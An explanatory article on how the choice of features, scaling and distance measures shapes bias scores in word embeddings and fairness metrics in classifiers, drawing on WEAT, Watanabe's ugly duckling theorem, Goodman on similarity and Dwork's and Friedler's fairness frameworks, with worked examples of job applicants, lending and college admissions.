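# How the choice of features determines bias measurement in embeddings and classifiers

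## How people and words become vectors, and how bias is read from them

Bias measurement in machine learning tries to quantify how differently a system treats or portrays groups of people. The system may be a classifier, which sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", or an embedding, a large collection of lists of numbers that represent words, sentences or images. Both rely on a description of a person or word, not on the person or word itself, and someone chose what to include in that description before any measurement began.

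A designer first picks the properties to record, called features, such as age, a test score or the brightness of a pixel, and codes each one as a number. The numbers, written in a fixed order, form a vector. All the possible vectors form a vector space, in which every person or word is a point. A distance measure is used to calculate how close two points are, and the software uses these distances, or some other calculation on the vectors, to produce a decision or a score. The features, their coding and the resulting vector together make up the representation.

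*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) uses the body mass index as a small example in its chapter *Classification*. The index takes two features, height in metres and weight in kilograms, and divides weight by height squared. A doctor who treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using it as a classifier. The index tends to overstate the risk for taller people, so its errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others, even though its only inputs are height and weight.

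### Three applicants

Suppose an employer describes job applicants by years of experience and by a test score out of ten. Applicant A is (4, 8), B is (4, 6) and C is (7, 8). The straight-line distance between two applicants is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A and B differ only by two points on the test, so they are 2 apart. A and C differ only by three years of experience, so they are 3 apart, and B is closer to A than C is.

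Now the employer reports the same test on a 100-point scale. The scores become 80, 60 and 80, so A is 20 from B but still 3 from C, which makes C the nearest to A. Though the people are the same, this can change a prediction about A. If the employer predicts A's performance from that of the most similar past employee, and B did badly while C did well, the prediction changes from bad to good.

The scale of the test scores determines how much they count relative to experience. On the ten-point scale, one point counts as much as one year of experience; on the 100-point scale, the same improvement counts as much as ten years. A's nearest neighbour switches from B to C once the employer multiplies the original scores by more than 1.5. Leaving out a feature has an even stronger effect, since A and C are identical if the employer uses only test scores, and A and B are identical if it uses only experience.

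A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For these three applicants, this puts A exactly as far from B as from C, at about 2.12. A fourth applicant with twenty years of experience and an ordinary test score would break the tie, because the wider spread of experience would shrink the gap between A and C. Standardised features are therefore still weighted, and the weights depend on who is in the pool of applicants.

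### When nobody writes the columns

Anyone can read the columns of the employer's table. For words, designers usually let a computer work out the numbers from text instead. They still choose the corpus (the body of text), the unit that gets a vector, the training objective and the number of dimensions. The resulting columns have no names, and no single column means "female" or "medical".

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described the methods behind word2vec, a widely used family of word embeddings. One method, skip-gram, learns to predict the words around each word in a text. The team trained on about six billion tokens (roughly, words) of Google News, kept the million most frequent words, and considered up to ten words on either side of each word, giving distant words less weight. In one trial on 783 million words,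 lengthening the vectors from 50 numbers to 600 raised accuracy from 23.2 to 50.4 per cent on questions such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big".

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, set out the arithmetic of a later version of skip-gram. Every word w and every context c has a vector, and the model gives the probability that the pair really occurred in the text as

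p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

where w·c is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur in the corpus and lowers it for pairs made up at random, of which Levy and Goldberg used fifteen for every real one. Words that keep similar company should then end up with similar vectors, although the two researchers noted that they had no formal proof of this.

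They then changed what counts as a context while keeping the corpus (English Wikipedia) and the basic algorithm. In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", if the context is the two words on either side, the contexts of "discovers" are "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with", and "telescope" is out of range. If the context consists of grammatical relations, the contexts of "discovers" are its subject ("scientist"), its object ("star") and its instrument ("telescope"), and "Australian" is no longer included.

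The neighbours changed accordingly. With a window of five words on each side, the closest word to "hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels, was "dumbledore", its headmaster. With grammatical contexts it was "sunnydale", and most of the other words on the list were also schools. The nearest word to "florida" changed from "gainesville", a city in the state, to "texas". "Batman" kept much the same superhero companions throughout. The three-applicant problem therefore also arises in a learned space, but here the designer's choice of description affects some words much more than others, which matters for measurement.

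The choice of unit also affects what can be measured. GloVe, another common embedding, has one vector per written form, so "Will" the name and "Will" the verb at the start of a sentence share a vector, and a phrase of several words has none. Researchers comparing occupations in GloVe with labour statistics had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

### Reading a bias score from an embedding

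"Bias" has two meanings in this field. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a learner prefer one generalisation over another, and without such assumptions a learner could not generalise beyond its examples. Social bias is an association or a pattern of decisions that stereotypes or disadvantages a group of people.

Most bias scores for embeddings start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

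cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so an applicant at (2, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1 with applicant A at (4, 8), despite having half the experience and half the score. The straight-line distance between them is about 4.5.

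Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, built the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, on this measure. (The journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, has a more cautious title.) Their model was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. The analyst picks two lists of seed words, X and Y, to stand for two groups or qualities, and calculates for any other word w

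s(w, X, Y) = mean cos(w, x) − mean cos(w, y)

with the first mean taken over the words x in X and the second over the words y in Y. Suppose, with invented figures, that "nurse" has similarities of 0.50 and 0.40 with "she" and "her", and of 0.30 and 0.20 with "he" and "his". Its association is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, on the female side.

To compare two sets of target words of equal size, P and Q, the test uses an effect size:

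d = (mean s over P − mean s over Q) / standard deviation of s over all words in P and Q

If "nurse" and "librarian" score 0.20 and 0.10 while "engineer" and "architect" score −0.10 and −0.20, the means differ by 0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.16 and d is about 1.9. This is near the maximum, since Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that d always lies between −2 and 2. Because d is divided by the standard deviation, it can be large even when the raw associations are small, as long as the two sets separate cleanly. The accompanying significance test shuffles the target words between P and Q in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the one observed.

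In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Typically European American names were closer than typically African American names to pleasant words (1.41), and male names were closer than female names to career words relative to family words (1.81). The human version of the career test had given 0.72, but that figure is not on the same scale as 1.81 because the subjects in the psychological test are people, while those in WEAT are words.

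A second kind of score looks for a direction in the space. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and used the difference as a gender axis. For a sturdier version they took ten such pairs, among them woman–man and daughter–son, and extracted the top principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. With this direction g scaled to length 1, the part of a word's vector that lies along it is the projection

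(w · g) g

and the sign of w · g tells which end of the axis the word leans towards. On the she–he axis of a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist. The furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege.

For a whole embedding, the same team averaged over a list N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = mean over N of |cos(w, g)|^c

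The absolute value stops female and male leanings from cancelling out, and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any overlap with the gender direction counts in full, while at c = 1 a small overlap counts only a little. For 327 occupations, the measured bias at c = 1 was 0.08. The analyst judges which words should be neutral and so belong in the list N. That list includes "nurse" but not "aunt", since "aunt" is female by definition and its leaning isn't counted as bias.

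*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) shows that WEAT and projection both reduce to w · (x − y) when there is a single pair of seed words, x and y, and all vectors are scaled to length 1. They differ when the analyst supplies more than one pair, because WEAT averages similarities and projection estimates a common direction.

Both scores date from the time of static word vectors, but the approach is still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, lists association tests on embeddings as one of three ways to evaluate bias in language models. The other two are examining the text a model generates and examining the probabilities it assigns to words.

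### Reading a disparity from a classifier

A classifier uses features to predict a target variable, such as whether a borrower will repay. It usually calculates a score and compares it with a threshold. To measure a disparity, the analyst also needs a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion that divides people into groups.

Deleting that attribute from the data is not enough, because other features can act as proxies for it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlated slightly with being female. One such feature predicts sex only weakly, but the hundreds in a browsing history can together predict it well. A classifier trained without the attribute may therefore make essentially the same decisions as one trained with it.

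Bias in a classifier is commonly measured as a gap between groups in selection rate or in error rates. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. A classifier satisfies demographic parity when this rate is equal across groups. Error rates take the true outcome into account. In lending, the true positive rate is the share approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among those who would not. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use "equalized odds" to mean that both rates match across groups, and "equal opportunity" to mean that only the true positive rates must match.

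The hypothetical figures below show how much the two kinds of gap can differ. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and considers two rules that treat group 1 the same way.

| | Group 1, either rule | Group 2, rule I | Group 2, rule II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 36 | 36 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 9 | 24 |
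| Selection rate | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% | 40% |

Rule I has a selection gap of 15 percentage points and no gap in error rates. Rule II has no selection gap, but its false positive rates differ by 25 points. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it allows cases like rule II, where a lender can meet it by choosing carefully from one group and approving poor risks from the other. They add that even a perfect predictor would fail demographic parity where repayment rates differ between groups. Their own criteria have a different weakness, because they depend on the target variable being a reliable record of who deserved what.

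Both kinds of gap are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning they are calculated from only the decisions, the group labels and, for error rates, the true outcomes, without using the features. This makes them practical for an outsider auditing a secret credit score. But two classifiers built on quite different descriptions of people get the same result if their decisions and errors are distributed in the same way, and the researchers prove that no test of this kind can always tell apart situations that intuition would judge differently. They write that going further would require subjective interpretation or causal assumptions about particular features.

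### Three views of what the numbers mean

Opinions differ on whether to go further, and on what assumptions. Some hold that no description is neutral, because similarity depends on a choice of which properties count and by how much. There is a formal proof to this effect. On this view, any measurement of bias is relative to the chosen description. Others attribute the problem to what analysts assume the features measure. For example, an employer who uses a test score to measure ability has a biased description if the score tracks ability better in one group than in another. A third view, which mainly concerns embeddings, is that their associations reflect facts about language and society, and that a bias score detects regularities that existed before anyone chose a method.

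These positions imply different results when an analyst changes only one choice. If associations record facts, a bias score should stay roughly the same when the analyst swaps one sensible list of seed words for another, or one distance measure for another. If no description is neutral, there is no general reason to expect this stability. For classifiers, the contested choices are how to define the groups, which characteristics to use or hold constant, and which outcome to predict. Those who focus on what features measure expect disparities to change with these choices, but in ways an analyst can explain and sometimes correct.

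They also differ on whether tests can show that one representation is better than another. If every description reflects someone's priorities, tests can show this only for a given purpose. If bias enters at the link between feature and quality, tests can show it by checking that link. If the associations are facts, tests can show it by comparing the representations with outside records such as employment statistics.

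## The view that no description is neutral

When the employer moved the test from a ten-point to a 100-point scale, the applicant nearest to A changed from B to C. On the view that no description is neutral, A doesn't really resemble either one more than the other. Satosi Watanabe, a theorist of pattern recognition, gave the formal argument for this in his "theorem of the ugly duckling", published in 1969.

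### Counting every predicate

In this theorem, a predicate is anything that is either true or false of each object, such as "scored eight". Predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one, so each predicate corresponds to the set of objects it is true of. With n objects there are 2^n such sets, because each object can be either in the set or out of it.

For any two of the objects, x and y, exactly 2^(n−2) predicates are true of both, because each of the other n − 2 objects can either satisfy the predicate or not. This number depends only on n, so it is the same for every pair. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) predicates are true of x but not y, 2^(n−2) of y but not x, and 2^(n−2) of neither. Any two different objects therefore match on half of all predicates and differ on the other half.

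For the three applicants, with their scores on the ten-point scale, there are 2^3 = 8 predicates.

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for the job | yes | yes | yes |
| Has four years' experience | yes | yes | no |
| Scored eight | yes | no | yes |
| Scored six or has seven years' experience | no | yes | yes |
| Has four years' experience and scored eight | yes | no | no |
| Scored six | no | yes | no |
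| Has seven years' experience | no | no | yes |
| Scored six and has seven years' experience | no | no | no |

Each pair shares exactly two predicates. All three people applied for the job, A and B also have the same years of experience, and A and C have the same score. B and C also share "scored six or has seven years' experience", which looks contrived because they have neither figure in common. But the employer needs a reason to leave it out or count it for less than "scored eight", and counting shared predicates doesn't provide one. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, by this count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

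People and software can pick out an ugly duckling because they count differences over a short list of features. Suppose the employer asks three yes/no questions: whether the applicant has more than five years' experience, scored more than seven, and speaks French. Only C speaks French. A and B differ on one answer, A and C on two, and B and C on three, so C is the odd one out. If the employer replaces the French question with one about a driving licence, which A and C hold but B does not, then A and B differ on two answers, A and C on one, and B and C on three, so B is the odd one out.

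The employer could try to avoid choosing by counting everything the answers can express, including combinations such as "speaks French or scored more than seven, but not both". Three questions allow 2^3 = 8 different sets of answers, and 2^8 = 256 rules can assign a yes or a no to each set. In general, according to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, k questions give 2^(2^k) rules, and exactly half of them give the same result for any two people whose answers differ.

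C speaks French and A doesn't. Each rule has a partner that gives the same result for everyone who doesn't speak French and the opposite result for everyone who does. Switching from a rule to its partner reverses C's result but not A's, so A and C match under exactly one rule in each pair, or 128 of the 256. The same argument works for A and B using the test score, and for B and C using any of the three questions. If every rule counts equally, then, any two of the three people are as similar as any other two.

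The theorem itself is only a result about counting. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out two further assumptions needed to conclude that everything resembles everything else equally. The first is that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and the second is that resemblance depends on how many properties two things do and don't share. Together with the theorem, they imply that a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie, which Blumson calls "barely believable".

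Many philosophers would drop the assumption about properties and hold that only some predicates correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that this is harder than it looks. David Armstrong, for example, excluded negative and "either/or" properties, but on Blumson's analysis his theory leaves each object with at most one property, so no two things resemble each other. Blumson instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. This avoids the absurd conclusion but requires an account of where the weights come from.

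### Goodman's case against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) and used it against several definitions of similarity. Requiring only one shared property makes everything similar to everything, while requiring all properties to be shared makes nothing similar to anything else. Comparing the number of shared properties fails because, as Watanabe showed, any two things share the same number. One could instead add up the importance of the shared properties, but Goodman replies that importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest.

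Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport. The pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about its owner and destination, so they would group the same bags differently. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would pair the first with the third. Even when only pitch is compared, it can be unclear which notes are most alike. Middle C is closer in vibrations per second to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, but Goodman asks whether it is really more like the D.

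He compares similarity with motion, which also needs a frame of reference. A statement that an object is moving is complete once someone says what it is moving in relation to. But once someone says that two applicants are similar in having scored eight, the word "similar" adds nothing to the fact that both scored eight. A rule that similar people should get similar treatment is likewise empty until someone says which respects count.

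The argument also applies to prediction, and so to classifiers. Goodman imagines plotting measurements, such as the pressure of a material against its volume, and finding that they fall on a straight line. A new point on the line would be like the old ones, but so would a point anywhere else, because some curve passes through it and all the others. He had earlier made a related point with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined later. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

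In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists known as numerical taxonomists tried to avoid such choices by applying algorithms to plain measurements of organisms, hoping for a classification free of theory. According to Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on natural classification, the groups changed when the researchers changed the principal components, the combined measurements used to summarise the data. They also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong together. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70 per cent, while other biologists chose 90, 95 or even 99. The same techniques are now standard for comparing gene sequences, but there the biologist has already decided in what respect to compare.

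Goodman did allow that some measures of similarity are better founded than others. If many laboratory methods for comparing colours or tones produce closely matching maps, he wrote, distance on such a map deserves to be the standard measure for those qualities under the conditions of the experiments. So a measurement can be relative to a choice of method and still give similar results across many methods. Whether bias scores do so has to be tested by experiment, since neither Goodman's argument nor Watanabe's theorem settles it.

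### How context limits the choice

The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, agreed with Goodman that things are similar only in particular respects, but denied that these respects are arbitrary. They held that the context and the act of comparing determine the respects, in ways that psychologists can predict.

Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent picked Sweden and 36 per cent picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent picked Sweden and 60 per cent picked Hungary. Tversky had predicted this shift from how other people sorted the countries. They grouped Austria with Sweden by political system when Poland was on the list, but with Hungary by geography when Norway took Poland's place.

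Medin and colleagues also showed that a comparison can affect which features people see. They asked 24 students to compare pairs of drawings, many of which included an ambiguous figure, such as a comb-like shape that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Students tended to see the same number of prongs in the ambiguous shape as in the clear one next to it. On average, each ambiguous drawing received 15.75 descriptions that fitted the neighbouring shape and 4.86 that didn't.

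Against Goodman, the psychologists add that most judgments of similarity combine several properties, so a theory must explain how people combine them as well as which ones they select. Tversky's formula for this, the contrast model, is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A)

where A and B are the sets of features that a person considers for the objects a and b. The three terms cover the features that both objects have, those that only a has and those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When α is larger than β, the features peculiar to the first object count for more, and the order of comparison matters. This fits Tversky's finding that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce such a result, because cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u).

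This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is too vague for science, but it is less helpful for measuring bias in software. The thirsty person at the table supplies a context without thinking about it. A static word embedding has the same vectors whether an employer or a translator uses it, so the analyst has to supply the context by choosing the words and the distance measure. Medin and colleagues also note that critics could say similarity ratings look stable only because experimenters and their subjects share assumptions about what matters, a "hidden contract". Bias scores might likewise look stable across studies only because the researchers all made the same choices.

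### The input space as a modelling decision

For a classifier, the designer settles much of the context by choosing the input space, the set of all descriptions that the chosen features allow. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that the usual way of talking about machine learning hides this choice. Researchers commonly assume that their data come from a true probability distribution over X and Y, where X is the input space and Y the outcome. Learning then aims to approximate P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the features. This account takes X as given, so there seems to be a true probability to find no matter which features X contains.

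Höltgen and Williamson use the example of a person's risk of developing lung cancer in the next year. People usually take this to be the share of similar people who develop it, but the share depends on whether "similar" refers only to age and sex or also to country, diet and smoking. If enough attributes have to match, the only similar person left is the one in question. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Höltgen and Williamson point out that it also affects classifiers that learn from neighbouring cases as well as identical ones, because the input space determines which cases are neighbours.

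In a second example, a lender has millions of records, but only three fit a description that includes a very high income and other favourable attributes. Two of these three people happened to default. Taken literally, the true probability of default for this description is two thirds, and the lender should refuse the next such applicant. But one or two more cases could change the figure substantially. The lender needs a pattern that works well on average, and Höltgen and Williamson hold that this is all a classifier can offer.

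They tested how much such choices matter by comparing models trained on one year of income data from the four largest US states with models trained on four years. Accuracy hardly differed, but for carefully tuned models about a tenth of the predictions changed by at least 10 per cent. That experiment varied the population, not the features. In an earlier paper, Höltgen and a colleague removed a feature, the protected attribute. On three large datasets, this reduced disparate impact, a measure of unequal selection rates, by 15 to 80 per cent and hardly reduced accuracy. The designer's choice of features therefore made a large difference to the disparity, even though proxies for the attribute may have remained in the data.

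Talk of true probabilities can also protect a system from criticism. Austria's public employment service used a statistical model to help allocate job training. It answered critics by claiming that the model's predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If Höltgen and Williamson are right, a jobseeker has no single real chance. The service chose which facts about jobseekers to record, and it owed the jobseekers a justification for that choice.

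Some input spaces are still better than others. A model of lung cancer that ignores smoking will predict worse than one that includes it, and anyone with suitable records can check this. Designers also don't control what they find once they have chosen an input space. The employer decides whether to ask about French but not whether C speaks it. Once the questions and the distance measure are settled, which applicants are close together is a matter of fact.

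### Can anyone defend the weights?

Watanabe's theorem assumes that every predicate has the same weight, so it doesn't apply where there is a good reason to weight some more than others. In medicine, causes may provide such a reason. Smoking, for example, deserves more weight than the colour of a patient's car because it contributes to cancer. A more ambitious approach is to look for weights that don't depend on the subject matter.

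Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposed weighting each predicate by the length of the computer program that generates it. A program that outputs a set of objects can stand for the predicate that is true of exactly those objects. A program p with length |p| gets the weight e^(−β|p|), so that short programs count for more, and β sets how much more. Z(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output includes x, and Z(x, y) is the total for those whose output includes both x and y. The cost of adding y to x is

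W = −(1/β) ln [Z(x, y) / Z(x)]

and a low cost means that y is similar to x. The terms come from physics, with program length in the role of energy and β in that of inverse temperature.

This breaks the tie in the applicant example. Suppose β is ln 2, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight, and each predicate has only one program. With invented lengths of one bit for "applied for the job", four for a predicate that names a single figure, and nine for one that joins two figures with "and" or "or", the weights are 0.5, 0.0625 and about 0.002. Adding A to B takes about 0.16 bits and adding C to B about 0.32, so B is closer to A. The contrived predicate that B and C share has almost no weight. At very high values of β, only the shortest program matters. As β approaches zero, the differences between objects disappear. Counting all predicates equally, whatever their length, gives Watanabe's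 ugly duckling theorem exactly.

The weakness is that program length depends on the programming language, so Imafuku has to fix one universal machine at the start. In a language with a short word for "scored six or has seven years' experience", B and C could come out as the most similar pair. By a standard result, the shortest programs for the same predicate in two such languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for long descriptions, but when predicates are only a few bits long, the fixed number can exceed every difference in length between them. This is the same problem as "grue", which looks complicated only to people who already have the word "green".

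Simplicity has some practical advantages when the objects being described are people. An applicant can check and challenge a short rule more easily than a long one, and simple rules are often safer when there are few examples to learn from. But a description may be short only because an institution already records that information. In a database with a column for postcodes, "lives in this postcode" is a very short predicate, while "stopped work for two years to care for a parent" may be long or impossible to express. Yet the postcode may be a proxy for race, and the career break may explain more about the applicant's record. Weighting descriptions by length would then favour whatever the database's designers chose to include. Simplicity can help to choose between descriptions that are already relevant to the job, but it can't show that they are relevant.

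### From inductive bias to unfairness

All classification is biased if "bias" means inductive bias, but the theorem does not show that all classification is unfair. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) traces the point about inductive bias to an argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. His suggestions for choosing among the many generalisations that fit a set of examples included knowledge of the subject, the intended use of the result, and simplicity.

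Waters and Honenberger separate this from unfairness by adopting the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails without being unfair to anyone. In AI systems, they distinguish error biases, where a model misrepresents the world; inequality biases, where a system treats people or data points from different groups differently; and process biases, where a system departs from an ideal way of reasoning. They stress that inductive bias is bias only in a "very limited sense". A learner that prefers one generalisation because of sound knowledge about the subject may be entirely unbiased by the standards of good reasoning. The need for a bias does not justify any particular one, because at least one generalisation that fits the examples will be wrong about every new case.

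On this account, the theorem requires treating predicates unequally, so the employer must give "scored eight" more weight than "scored six or has seven years' experience". Unfairness requires treating people unequally when they ought to be treated equally. Asking about French makes C the odd one out, and asking about a driving licence makes it B. The difference in French is relevant if the job is to interpret for French clients, but if the job is to drive a van, an applicant turned down for speaking no French has a reasonable complaint. The theorem holds in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them.

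Waters and Honenberger make a similar point about medicine, where giving more resources to patients at higher risk is unequal treatment but may be what a hospital should do. Their definition depends heavily on the words "contextually relevant", and Goodman could object that relevance is as volatile as importance. But an institution has often already committed itself to a standard. Waters and Honenberger describe a charity that has promised to rank requests for emergency food first by severity of need and then by distance from its stores. A review finds that the charity put requests from some places at the bottom of the list, however severe the need. The reviewers don't need a neutral description of the people who asked for food to show that the charity broke its own rule, but they do have to assume that its records capture severity of need equally well in every place.

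## The view that bias depends on what features are assumed to measure

On the measurement view, bias enters a description through the link between a feature and the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is a quality such as need, ability or creditworthiness that nobody can record directly, and a feature is an imperfect sign of it. For example, if people in one town tend to play down their troubles when they ask the charity for food, its records make them look less needy than they are, and the charity ranks them too low even when it follows its own rule correctly. Anyone who calls a gap between groups biased or unbiased is therefore assuming something about how well the feature tracks the construct in each group.

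### Treating similar people similarly

The same feature can mean opposite things in two groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An employer who looks for talent by selecting for economics will pick the wrong people from the first group, even when hiring from both groups at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues concluded that equal selection rates are not enough for fairness and proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly.

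Their rule compares two distances. The first, d(x, y), is how different two people are with respect to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, D, is how differently the classifier treats them. The classifier may use chance, so M(x) stands for the probabilities of the various outcomes for person x. The rule, known as a Lipschitz condition, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the rule, so Dwork and colleagues look for the classifier that best serves the decision-maker's aims among those that satisfy it.

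Suppose six people apply to a college that admits everyone who scores at least 580 on a test. Group A's applicants score 560, 600 and 640, and group B's score 510, 550 and 590, so the college admits two thirds of group A and one third of group B. Let d be the difference between two applicants' scores divided by 200. The A applicant with 560 and the B applicant with 590 are 0.15 apart, so their chances of admission may differ by at most 15 percentage points, but under the cut-off they differ by 100. A lottery would satisfy the rule if the chance of admission rose by half a percentage point for every point scored, from zero at 510 to 65 per cent at 640. It would give group A an average chance of 45 per cent and group B an average chance of 20 per cent.

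Dwork and colleagues prove a result implying that no classifier satisfying the rule can produce a larger gap here than those 25 percentage points. The limit is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance members of one group would have to move to match the other. Each B applicant has to move up by 50 points, which is a distance of 50/200, or 0.25.

All of this depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying the choice of d "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. Ideally, d reflects the truth about who is similar. Otherwise, they suggest using the best approximation that society can agree on, which should be public and open to revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Their method works the same way whether or not d is correct.

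They also allow for adjusting it. Some admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and one argument for doing so is that the scores miss potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. If a regulator adds 50 points to every B score before calculating d, the B applicant with 550 counts as identical to the A applicant with 600. The earthmover distance falls to zero, so every classifier that satisfies the rule must give both groups the same average chance. The rule therefore permits a gap of 25 percentage points or no gap, depending on what the regulator believes the scores measure.

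### Constructs, observations and decisions

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian made assumptions about what features measure an explicit part of the mathematics. They describe a decision as passing through three spaces, each with its own measure of distance. The construct space represents people by the qualities the decision should depend on, such as intelligence or knowledge of a job. The observed space represents the same people by recorded features, such as an IQ score or years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or a predicted grade.

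Moving people from one space to another can change how far apart they are. The distortion of a mapping f from a space X to a space Y is the largest such change over all pairs of people p and q:

ρ = max |d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))|

Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if any two people within a distance ε of each other in the construct space receive decisions within ε′ of each other. Nobody can observe the construct space, so proving that a procedure is fair requires an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues name two assumptions that researchers commonly make.

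"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that distances between people in the observed space are almost the same as in the construct space. Under this assumption, a college can guarantee fairness by treating people with similar records similarly. If observation changes distances by at most δ and the decision changes them by at most δ′, two people within ε of each other in the construct space get decisions at most ε + δ + δ′ apart. According to Friedler and colleagues, no procedure can guarantee fairness without this assumption.

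"We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. The records may still distort the distances between groups much more than those within them, which Friedler and colleagues call structural bias. Under this assumption, the college should aim for non-discrimination, meaning that the whole process from construct to decision doesn't push groups apart or together in this way. They prove that the college can guarantee this by giving all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions.

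Each method goes wrong under the other method's assumption. Equalising decisions treats similar people differently if the records are faithful and the groups differ, while treating people according to their records carries bias into the decisions if the records are structurally biased. The two assumptions can both be false, but they can both be true only if the groups' records look nearly the same, so they can't both hold for the college's six scores.

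Even faithful records do not guarantee that a cut-off is fair by this definition. A college that accepts some applicants and rejects others has to draw a line somewhere, and unless there is a gap in the population at that point, two nearly identical people will fall on either side of it. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by using chance in the decision, but a college or a court may have good reasons not to.

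### Two readings of six scores

Here are the six applicants again, before and after the college adds 50 points to the scores of group B.

| Applicant | Recorded score | Admitted at 580? | Adjusted score | Admitted at 580? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 560 | no | 560 | no |
| A2 | 600 | yes | 600 | yes |
| A3 | 640 | yes | 640 | yes |
| B1 | 510 | no | 560 | no |
| B2 | 550 | no | 600 | yes |
| B3 | 590 | yes | 640 | yes |

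If the recorded scores are accurate, the original gap in selection rates is no evidence that the college treated anyone unfairly, because it admitted the three most able applicants. After the adjustment the selection rates are equal, but A1 has a complaint, because the college rejected A1 with a score of 560 and admitted B2 with 550.

If the groups are equal in ability, all 50 points are measurement bias. B2 is then as able as A2, but under the original rule the college admitted A2 and rejected B2. The adjustment corrects this. A1 has no grounds for complaint, because B2's real level is 600.

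The scores fit both readings equally well, so no calculation on them can show whether the gap is bias. The gap may also be partly a real difference between the groups and partly structural bias. If 20 of the 50 points are measurement error, the corrected B scores are 530, 570 and 610. B2 then has more ability than A1, but both are still below the cut-off, and the selection rates stay at two thirds and one third. B2 gets in only if the error is at least 30 points, so the college needs to know how large the error is as well as whether there is one.

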